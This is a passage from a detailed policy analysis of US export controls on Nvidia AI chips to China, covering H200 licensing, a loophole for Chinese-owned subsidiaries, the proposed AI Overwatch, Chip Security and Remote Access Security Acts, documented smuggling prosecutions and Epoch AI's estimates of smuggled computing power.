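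Reuters reported in November that a much larger number of H200s, about 600,000, were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. At the same prices they would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them in that quarter's sales. An H200 does arithmetic about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, so the chips in Hong Kong would match about 1.2 million Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026. Beijing was giving up a lot of computing power to protect its own industry, at least for the time being.

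On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Huang had resigned the week before but was chief executive again when he testified on 3 December. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia also left the sales out of its next forecast.

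This record makes one of Warren's claims hard to defend as a description of what was happening in June. In a statement that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) released on the day of the hearing, she warned that Congress could not be a bystander while "millions more American chips are sent to China". Legal H200 sales were then close to zero, and even the later deliveries and the chips in Hong Kong together come to well under a million. Feith's statement about April does not settle the question, because it concerned only the H200, and Chinese companies also obtained H20s, smuggled chips and Blackwells bought abroad. All of these together might total millions, but that total would combine weak chips with powerful ones and several years' purchases with a single year's, and some of the figures are very uncertain.

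### How subsidiaries could buy Blackwells

The United States first controlled AI chips mainly by destination. A seller needed a licence to send one to Shenzhen but not to Kuala Lumpur, even if a Chinese company owned the buyer there. Feith told the committee that controls had covered Chinese companies both in China and abroad since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the notice posted on 31 May, gives the date as 17 November 2023, and the bureau is the better authority on its own rule. From then on, a seller needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer was. The same applied to buyers from other countries under an American arms embargo.

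In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the most powerful chips anywhere in the world. Because the rule covered other foreign buyers too, BIS moved its existing restriction on Chinese-owned buyers of these chips into it. The Trump administration disliked the rule, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. Feith thought there were some good reasons for dropping the rule. But BIS neither formally replaced it nor moved the older restriction back, so the restriction on selling these chips to Chinese subsidiaries existed only in a rule that the government had said it would not enforce.

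The law firm Baker McKenzie traces these changes in *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. By its account, BIS had moved the restriction only for the more powerful chips, while the 2023 clause stayed in place throughout for a less powerful class of AI chips. The odd result was that a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia clearly needed a licence for the weaker chips, but it was unclear whether it needed one for Blackwells.

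Chris McGuire, who made the comparison of Nvidia and Huawei that Feith had used, gave a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia as an example of the kind of buyer the rule affects. Tom's Hardware quoted his post in *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy*. The example illustrates the rule and is not evidence that Tencent used the gap. A subsidiary like this could install the servers in a local data centre and let its parent use them over the internet, without the chips ever entering China.

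BIS said on 31 May that exporters had been asking whether the 2023 restriction still applied to the most powerful chips, and wrote, "The answer is yes." It reasoned that it had stopped enforcing only the Diffusion Rule's new provisions, and that the restriction on Chinese-owned buyers was older. If BIS is right, there was never a legal gap, and anyone who sold Blackwells to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence broke the law. Feith read the notice as evidence that a gap had existed, because BIS would not otherwise have needed to explain a policy that the president had stated repeatedly. His argument is better evidence of what companies probably believed than of what a court would decide.

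Until further notice, BIS allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had, though it did not define the term. Export law normally forbids people from using goods they know were exported illegally, and Baker McKenzie thinks the notice offers relief from that prohibition. The notice therefore restricted new purchases but let these operators keep using the computing power they already had.

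The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found another defect shortly before. It concluded that BIS had not sent Congress and the head of the audit office the notices required to put its non-enforcement policy into effect. Baker McKenzie does not think this changes anything for exporters who follow the older rules. But the finding would be awkward for a company that defended itself by saying it had relied on the policy.

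Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips sold this way. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the best American chips might have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries for almost a year, but that the number was unclear. Tom's Hardware relayed a claim that the companies had acquired hundreds of thousands, which can't be confirmed without sales records. That many chips would matter more than the H200s that arrived in 2026, since a Blackwell is several times as powerful. Feith asked Congress to get a full account from BIS of what had been shipped, to whom and on what advice.

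McGuire suspected a related gap in the manufacturing rules. A Chinese company that cannot buy an Nvidia chip might design its own and pay an advanced factory such as TSMC's to make it. Another American rule requires factories to check such customers carefully, but he pointed out that the notice of 31 May did not make clear whether BIS was enforcing it. In November 2026, BIS tightened that rule and began to require licences for AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

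### The Affiliates Rule

The 31 May notice concerned AI chips and where a buyer's parent company is headquartered. The Affiliates Rule, which the administration shelved in 2025, concerned ownership by companies on the Entity List and would have applied to a much wider range of goods.

Suppose a Chinese electronics company is on the list and owns 50% of a trading company that is not. An American supplier needs a licence to sell the electronics company a testing machine that it can sell to anyone else in China without one. That includes the trading company, provided the supplier has no reason to think the machine will be passed on. The Affiliates Rule would have treated the trading company as listed too, without BIS having to find it, investigate it and add its name.

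The electronics company could avoid a rule based on a fixed percentage by reducing its stake to 49%. The rule also requires suppliers to find out who owns their customers, which can be difficult when the owners are shell companies in several countries. But without the rule, BIS has to identify subsidiaries one at a time, and a listed company can set up a new subsidiary faster than several government departments can agree to list it.

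The rule was formally suspended for one year, so "shelved" slightly overstates what happened. On 5 March 2026 senators introduced a resolution to overturn the suspension, which The Lobby News lists as still awaiting a vote. Supporters of stricter controls do not always account for retaliation of the kind Beijing threatened. An administration negotiating over trade may decide that a rule is not worth that risk.

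### What the AI Overwatch Act would do

The AI Overwatch Act would put the restrictions on direct sales and on sales to subsidiaries into law, so BIS could not drop them by announcement. Banks introduced it on 30 April 2026 with two other Republicans, Cotton and Ricketts, and three Democrats, Warren, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides data-centre chips into "covered" chips, which BIS could still license, and "restricted" chips, for which it would have to refuse every application.

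A chip is covered if its total processing performance is at least 4,800. A weaker chip can also be covered if it has high performance for its area or can move data very quickly. The H20 meets the last condition. Its performance of about 2,370 is just below one of the performance limits, but its memory is almost three times as fast as the bill's limit. The main threshold for a restricted chip is 21,000, which is above the performance of the H200 and below that of the Blackwells at issue.

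| Chip | Total processing performance | Administration's policy in June 2026 | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | About 2,370 | Allowed since July 2025 | Covered: licence possible after notice to Congress |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Individual licences since January 2026 | Covered: licence possible after notice to Congress |
| B300, a top Blackwell | Over 50,000 | Not for sale to China | Restricted: no licence |

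The bill has a stricter limit for new products. Any data-centre chip first sold after 1 January 2026 would be restricted if its performance reached 4,800, less than a third of the H200's. This would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip just below 21,000, as it designed the H800 and the H20 to fall just below earlier limits. But the definition of restricted chips does not include the limits on data speed, so Nvidia could still design a successor to the H20 with slow arithmetic and even faster memory, and BIS could license it.

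The bill would make BIS require a separate licence for every sale of a covered chip to a company in China, or to a company elsewhere that has a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. This would settle whether sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries need a licence. The same restrictions would apply to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Existing licences, including those for the ten approved buyers of H200s, would end when the bill became law. Banks has correctly said that the bill writes President Trump's policy on Blackwells into law, but it would also undo the president's approval of H200 sales.

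Before granting a new licence, BIS would have to send the application to the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee and wait at least 30 days, or 60 for applications sent in the summer, when Congress is often away. BIS would have to name the buyer and the number of chips, and certify that the buyer has not supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities, directly or indirectly, and will not do so. It would also have to certify that the sale would not leave American buyers short of chips or memory, reduce America's lead in installed computing power or harm national security.

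Some of these certificates would be almost impossible to sign if read literally. If the United States has five times as much computing power as China, a sale that increases China's total by a tenth reduces the ratio to about 4.5. The bill does not define an adverse effect, so one official could call that change too small to do harm and the next might disagree. The promise about military use is even harder to make. At a Hudson Institute event on 25 June, Mast compared AI chips in China to a water supply that serves both civilians and soldiers, according to the transcript in the institute's *Securing America's AI Advantage* (2026). Anyone who accepts his comparison could not honestly certify a sale to any large Chinese company. The bill allows H200 sales in principle, but an administration that applied it strictly might approve none.

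Under the Senate bill, Congress would learn of a sale in advance but would have no new power to stop it. Mast added such a power to the version he offered as an amendment to the yearly defence bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), BIS could not issue a licence if Congress enacted a joint resolution against the sale within the waiting period. The president could veto the resolution, and probably would if his own officials had proposed the sale. Two-thirds of each chamber would then have to override him within weeks. In practice, either version would mainly delay and publicise sales, since officials would have to defend each one to named committees beforehand.

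BIS would also have to refuse all applications for covered chips until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". Among other things, the strategy would have to assess whether China would reduce its own chip production if it could buy American chips, the main point on which Feith and critics of export controls disagree. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so a commerce secretary could finish it within weeks to speed up H200 sales, or never finish it to keep the ban in place.

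The bill's faster export route would mostly benefit American cloud providers building data centres abroad. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes it more broadly, saying that the bill "fast tracks" exports to allies and partners for trusted American companies. A company with trusted status could send chips to most countries outside China and other embargoed destinations without the usual licences, as long as it or a subsidiary continued to own and control the chips. It would also have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership by investors from countries such as China to 10%, check its customers and complete yearly audits or attestations.

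A French or Japanese company that wanted to own its chips would gain nothing immediately, because the bill would only require BIS to consider extending the exemption to certain allied countries. Banks's office says continued American control is an advantage because it preserves strategic leverage. Flynn had warned the committee that some allies already feared that kind of control, so this part of the bill might help American cloud companies while giving their European customers another reason to look for local providers.

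### Whether selling to China strengthens America

The industry's first argument for selling chips abroad is that foreign sales fund research. The general point is sound. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, said that sales abroad made up about three-quarters of the American total in 2023, but this figure covers every kind of chip and every foreign country. It does not show how much American research depends on selling AI chips to China.

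Nvidia's recent experience suggests that it depends little on sales to China. The company forecast no Chinese data-centre revenue in August and left licensed chips out of its forecast again in November. Sales of $2.4 billion in a quarter are worth having, but Nvidia was able to plan without them. Banks made a cruder version of this argument at the Hudson Institute, saying that the companies' share prices were doing quite well. He also wanted chipmakers to meet American demand before they sold to China. If Americans would buy every chip that Nvidia can make, a sale to China replaces one at home and funds no extra research. That reasoning is weaker for older chips that Americans may no longer want, which could eventually include the H200.

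Nvidia has put more weight on keeping Chinese customers than on immediate revenue. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The main risk, which Epoch AI accepts, is that Chinese laboratories will improve Huawei's software by using it, and customers in other countries may then find Huawei a better alternative. This is the strongest part of Nvidia's case, and one year of revenue figures is not enough to test it.

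Nvidia had become more cautious by the end of the year. In its June letter declining Warren's invitation, the company emphasised its service to American researchers and businesses (NVIDIA, 2026). In November its new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). In December Huang told the Senate that the government sets policy and Nvidia's duty is to comply. He also admitted that until recently he had not understood the company's geopolitical position clearly enough.

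Feith answered Nvidia as he had answered Warren, saying that chips sold to China help Chinese companies compete with American ones in other countries. Nvidia earns money once from the sale, while American cloud and AI companies face a stronger rival for years. Mast made the same distinction, saying he believed Nvidia could go into China and defeat Huawei, but that this would not mean America had won. He added that Lockheed Martin would also earn more for research if it sold F-35 fighter jets to China, but that nobody suggests it should.

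The comparison with fighter jets assumes that AI chips are like weapons, which is one of the points the two sides dispute. Most buyers use AI chips for ordinary business, and a country that cannot buy the chips may still be able to rent them, which is not true of F-35s. Feith's commercial argument does not depend on the comparison, but he gave no figures to support that argument and named no contract that an American company had lost. Chinese companies short of chips might well use any extra ones for customers at home first. Subsidiaries that bought Blackwells in Malaysia or Singapore are a more direct example of what he feared, since their chips were already in a third country and could serve customers there.

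The effect of selling American chips in China depends on whether they replace Huawei chips or add to them. If they replace them, Nvidia weakens Huawei, and China's total computing power rises only by the difference in quality. If Huawei is already selling everything it can make, as the Institute for Progress argues, nearly all the computing power of the American chips is a gain for China, and Huawei loses little. The chips waiting in Hong Kong fit the second possibility fairly well. Beijing seems to have thought that large imports would hurt Huawei, perhaps by reducing future orders, but several companies wanted H200s enough to buy them anyway. Washington controls only the American side of this trade, and its permission to sell did not give Nvidia a secure market in China.

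The argument had also lost support in Congress by December. In June Scott had wanted controls that let American companies compete abroad. When Huang finally testified, Scott told him that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Scott was speaking largely about evasion of the rules, so he was not committing himself to a ban on licensed sales.

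### Who should set the limits

Flynn's other objection was that Congress should leave technical limits to BIS, the agency it had created to keep export controls up to date. He supported five House bills to strengthen the agency's licensing and enforcement.

The Overwatch Act is open to this criticism because it sets the numerical limits itself. BIS could not change them until two years after Commerce submitted its AI strategy. Even then, it would need a majority vote from an interagency committee and would have to consult Congress at least 30 days in advance. If the strategy took six months, the limits would be fixed for two and a half years. In that time, Huawei could release a chip as good as the H200. The limits would then prevent Nvidia from offering Chinese customers a new chip of the same quality as one they could buy at home.

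Flynn argues for leaving the matter to BIS partly to give businesses certainty, but BIS had not provided much of it. Within about a year, the administration blocked H20 sales and then allowed them, approved the H200 after refusing it, suspended the Affiliates Rule, and left exporters unsure whether they could sell Blackwells to Chinese subsidiaries. A company can at least plan around a fixed number in a statute, though it may be out of date, but an H200 buyer could not know in advance whether officials would sign the certificates required for each sale.

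The extra staff Flynn wanted would help BIS process licences and investigate buyers, but they would not have prevented the decisions Feith objected to, most of which were the administration's policy choices. Congress could answer part of Flynn's criticism by shortening the two-year freeze while keeping the vote and the notice. As written, the freeze would mostly prevent an administration from relaxing the rules, because BIS would keep its existing powers and could still refuse a licence for a chip below the statutory limits.

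## Smuggled chips and chips rented over the internet

A Chinese company that could not legally buy an American AI chip, either at home or through a foreign subsidiary, could still buy a smuggled one or rent time on one in another country. Smuggling was always a crime under American law, but renting was generally legal until November 2026. Feith urged the Senate to pass the Chip Security Act against smuggling and the Remote Access Security Act against renting.

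### How restricted servers reach China

AI chips usually ship inside servers, large computers that often hold eight chips each. A manufacturer has to ask who will use a server before exporting it, so a smuggling network needs a buyer in a country where the sale looks ordinary. Often this is a company in Southeast Asia that claims to be filling its own data centre. The company signs papers naming itself as the final user, then has a freight company repack the servers for China. Brokers in China can trade fairly openly, because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that America restricts. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), these brokers may charge up to about twice the manufacturer's price.

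In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged three men with running such an operation through Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for the company's own use. Many of the servers allegedly went from American factories to Taiwan and then to that company, which sent them on to China in unmarked boxes.

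Prosecutors say the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, to pass an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the dummies.

Feith described this to the committee as a $2.5 billion scheme to move servers to China through Malaysia. The prosecutors' announcement places the intermediary in Southeast Asia without naming a country, and it gives $2.5 billion as the value of everything the intermediary bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that most of those servers went to China, but the announcement gives the value of the servers sent there only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when it was at least $510 million.

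Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea settles his own guilt and makes it hard to argue that there was no smuggling, but it does not prove that Liaw took part or that the full $2.5 billion reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The court will sentence Sun in September 2027. Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027.

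Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) on the day of the charges. In August, it said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. That month, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that hid illegal exports. The nine included a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

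Other cases follow a similar pattern. On 1 October, American agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer Servers*, 2026). The records of five prosecutions describe seemingly legitimate companies, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026).

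None of these cases establishes what Nvidia knew. In November, 15 specialists in national security and AI policy, including McGuire, wrote to the Justice Department asking it to find out whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips, or had "deliberately blinded itself" to violations (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026).

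### How much computing power was smuggled

Feith told the committee that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second, so a Blackwell chip counts as more than one. The range comes from Epoch AI, which gives a 90% probability that the true figure lies within it. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

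Epoch AI combined two separate estimates. One starts with chips that left the legal supply chain. Indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to roughly 282,000 H100s. The smallest case involves a student with six chips. The two largest, Super Micro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed (111,000), account for nearly nine-tenths of the total.

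The Megaspeed figure is much weaker evidence than an indictment. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but the gap does not show where they went. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, adds that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

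Epoch AI therefore reduces the total to allow for false reports and chips that never arrived, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its model repeats the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain numbers, but a single calculation shows roughly how it works. Counting three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If four-fifths of the reporting is accurate, that leaves 153,000. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's own median from this method is about 530,000.

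The detection rate affects the estimate far more than the other assumptions do. The same calculation gives 1.5 million with a rate of 10% and 190,000 with a rate of 80%, a spread that covers nearly all of Epoch AI's range for this method. The central assumption of 25% comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Like server smuggling, those crimes leave records that can expose earlier offences, but they are otherwise not very similar to it, and there is little direct evidence for any particular rate.

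The other estimate starts from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers and that most sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips each. It assumed larger sales were possible while Washington was blocking the H20 in 2025. It then added chips that buyers smuggled in without a dealer. This method gives a median of about 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

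Averaging the two methods' results produced the narrower range that Feith quoted, because a high result from one often offsets a low result from the other. But both methods depend heavily on what journalists happened to find, and both may count some of the same chips. If they are wrong in the same direction, the combined range is too narrow.

Feith's "about a third" applies only to the median estimate. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's total, its legal imports and domestic production come to about 1.3 million. With that figure fixed, the smuggled share ranges from 18% to 55%. Epoch AI also says the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in known cases equal about a quarter of China's legal and domestic supply, which implies that this supply is slightly under 1.2 million.

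| Smuggled through 2025, in H100-equivalents | Share if the rest is 1.3 million | Share if the rest is 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low end) | 18% | 19% |
| 660,000 (median) | About a third | 35% |
| 1.6 million (high end) | 55% | 57% |

Both versions are consistent with Epoch AI's statement that, at the high end, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled. The uncertainty is wider than the range in the table because China's legal and domestic supply is also an estimate. Even the low end is a lot of computing power. At the median, the smuggled chips would roughly match Huawei's expected 2026 output of 1.5 million chips, if each of those has about half the computing power of an H100.

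Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI based its estimate of the Chinese market on the CNAS method.

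Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have more reason to hide such shipments from Malaysian customs than from Chinese customs. At the price per unit of computing power in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap is evidence of large-scale smuggling through Malaysia but not proof, because two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for recording where goods come from.

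### Why enforcement is difficult

BIS can put a suspected intermediary on the Entity List without waiting for a criminal conviction. Feith complained that BIS was adding few names in 2026, citing in part the growing evidence of smuggling. He said that the Commerce Department had taken some action in Southeast Asia, but that apparently no new listings or known major investigations had followed the Super Micro indictment.

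The number of listings is an imperfect measure of enforcement. Shell companies are easy to replace, and an investigator may prefer to keep a suspect off the list while gathering evidence. Commerce had also sent some companies private letters restricting particular sales, and the count does not include those letters. Feith considered them no substitute for a public list. His argument is strong for smuggling, because only the company that receives a private letter gets the warning.

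BIS is also a small agency for this job. In 2023, CNAS analysts found that it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Flynn told the committee that the agency's work had grown considerably and that licence applications had increased. Congress had raised its budget by $44 million the year before, and Flynn supported a further increase of $215 million, or about 90%, which implies a rise from about $240 million to about $455 million. If the buyers in the Super Micro case resold $2.5 billion of servers at one and a half times the price, they would have taken in $1.25 billion more than they paid, about five times BIS's annual budget before the increase.

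The extra money would also have to cover licensing, where Flynn's members want faster decisions. It would not guarantee that officials used their powers. In November, House Democrats asked for records to find out whether officials had mishandled the Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Warehouse inspections may also miss smuggling if inspectors see only correctly labeled boxes.

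### What the Chip Security Act would require

A working AI chip can help prove where it is. Under one method, the maker gives each chip a secret digital key that is very hard to copy. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the computer measures the delay. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be.

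The limit comes from the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. In practice it would need longer, because light travels more slowly in optical fibre and cables rarely follow a straight line.

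A fast reply can therefore rule out most of China, but a slow one proves little because a busy network also causes delays. The method is also imprecise near borders, so it may not distinguish northern Vietnam from southern China. A smuggler could keep a chip off the internet, but its failure to reply would be a reason to investigate. Dummy servers could not reply at all. In a scheme like the one alleged at Super Micro, missing replies from the first few hundred servers might have stopped later deliveries, even if nobody recovered the servers already in China.

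The Chip Security Act, as Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department six months to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with its location verification. Commerce and the Defense Department would also spend a year studying whether chips should have further security features.

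Flynn warned that tracking would feed foreign fears of an American "kill switch". He objected to the legal mandate more than to the technology, since he accepted that companies sometimes have good commercial reasons to verify a chip's location. Fears of a kill switch can reduce sales. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 could be tracked and shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied.

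Supporters of the bill reply that verifying a chip's location is different from controlling the chip, because it doesn't require reading a customer's data or switching anything off. Nvidia has built optional software that can do much of this verification, as Reuters reported in December 2025, so the bill would mainly make verification mandatory.

The supporters are right about the mechanism, but this does not fully answer Flynn. Feith said the bill would require measures to "detect and prevent" diversion, and a location check can only detect it. The planned study of further features gives foreign buyers some reason to wonder whether remote shutdown might come later. An explicit ban on remote shutdown in the final law would remove much of that worry and leave the location check intact. The commercial risk also seems modest for now, because few customers can find chips as good as Nvidia's elsewhere.

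Location verification would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. A chip in a Malaysian data centre would correctly report its location while a company in Shanghai used it to train a model.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

Export law traditionally applies when goods, software or technical information move to another country or a foreign recipient. A cloud company that rents out a chip keeps the chip and sells a service. The customer sends data and instructions and receives answers or a trained model. A chip in Ashburn, Virginia, one of Feith's examples, never leaves the United States. A chip in Malaysia was exported when the Malaysian company imported it, and renting it later to a Chinese customer did not count as another export. Epoch AI, whose smuggling estimate leaves out rented chips, wrote in April 2026 that such rentals were generally permitted, except for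 certain prohibited uses and customers on sanctions lists.

Developers can also use chips abroad without sending their data over the internet. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) relayed. They planned to take the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports.

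Renting gives the United States some advantages over selling. The owner of the data centre can keep records of its customers and can cut one off, whereas a chip in China is out of reach. If the owner is American, the rent also goes to an American company. But a Chinese developer that has finished training a model no longer needs the chips that trained it, so cutting off its access afterwards achieves little. The US government also has limited knowledge of who rents what, so ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for a know-your-customer scheme similar to banks' identity checks.

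The Biden administration tried to deal with the problem by controlling where large data centres could be built and by whom. Its AI Diffusion Rule required licences worldwide and set quotas for individual countries. A company could get general permission to build data centres abroad if it met strict security standards and stayed within a quota, as the law firm King & Spalding explains. The rule also required a licence to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

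This would have limited the supply of chips that Chinese companies could rent abroad, but also affected many buyers with no connection to China. The SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, complained that the rule covered mainstream and older products regardless of use or quantity. European officials feared that it would restrict their countries' access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and BIS abandoned the rule that month, so its new restrictions never took effect.

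### The November rule and the Remote Access Security Act

Five months after the hearing, the Trump administration issued its own restriction on renting chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. This is unusual for a BIS rule and suggests that the White House did not want to leave the matter to the agency alone.

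The rule regulates chip rental by controlling the chips' export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. The data centre's operator also needs a licence if it later begins serving such customers. The bureau decides each application individually. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see on shopping sites and social media.

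Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million, either in one data centre or across several that work together. The limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H200s, or fewer than 240 of its B300s. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800s to train its V3 model in 2024, which would be about 2.7 times the limit. Under the rule, Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for many business uses, but not enough in one place for a training run of that size at that speed. A company could try to rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres, but splitting one training run between them would be slow and difficult.

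Data centres that already provided more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable". Many of the operators bought their chips when renting them to Chinese customers seemed legal, and some might challenge BIS if it tried to punish them.

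The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer basis for regulating chip rentals. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from which BIS gets most of its powers, to cover a foreign person's use of a controlled chip over a network as well as the chip's export. The bill would not itself ban any rental. BIS would still have to write rules on which customers and uses need a licence, but it would no longer have to tie those rules to an export.

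The difference matters most for chips in the United States. The November rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and its summary refers to overseas data centres. The rule therefore seems to let a Chinese company rent chips located in Virginia. The bill would let BIS restrict such rentals too.

Under either measure, American cloud companies would lose some Chinese customers and have to find out who owns the others, which is difficult when a customer uses intermediaries. Public figures for Chinese spending on American clouds are too incomplete to give a reliable total. A customer renting 760 H200s all year at an assumed $3 an hour per chip would pay about $20 million. Losing a few such customers would hardly matter to Amazon or Microsoft, especially if others were waiting for the chips, but it could hurt a smaller company that had built a data centre in Malaysia largely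 for Chinese clients.

The November rule also favours American companies over foreign ones. It requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent if the exporter files reports. BIS will have to check who owns or controls those companies. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

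The November rule may even bring American cloud companies some business, if Chinese customers who can no longer rent in Malaysia turn to data centres in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could take that business away, so it might cost these companies more than the rule does.

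## The machines that make chips

Controls on finished chips matter less if China can make enough good ones itself. To do that, it needs machines that come mainly from five companies: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Feith told the committee that chipmaking equipment might be the most important export-control issue.

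### How a factory makes a chip

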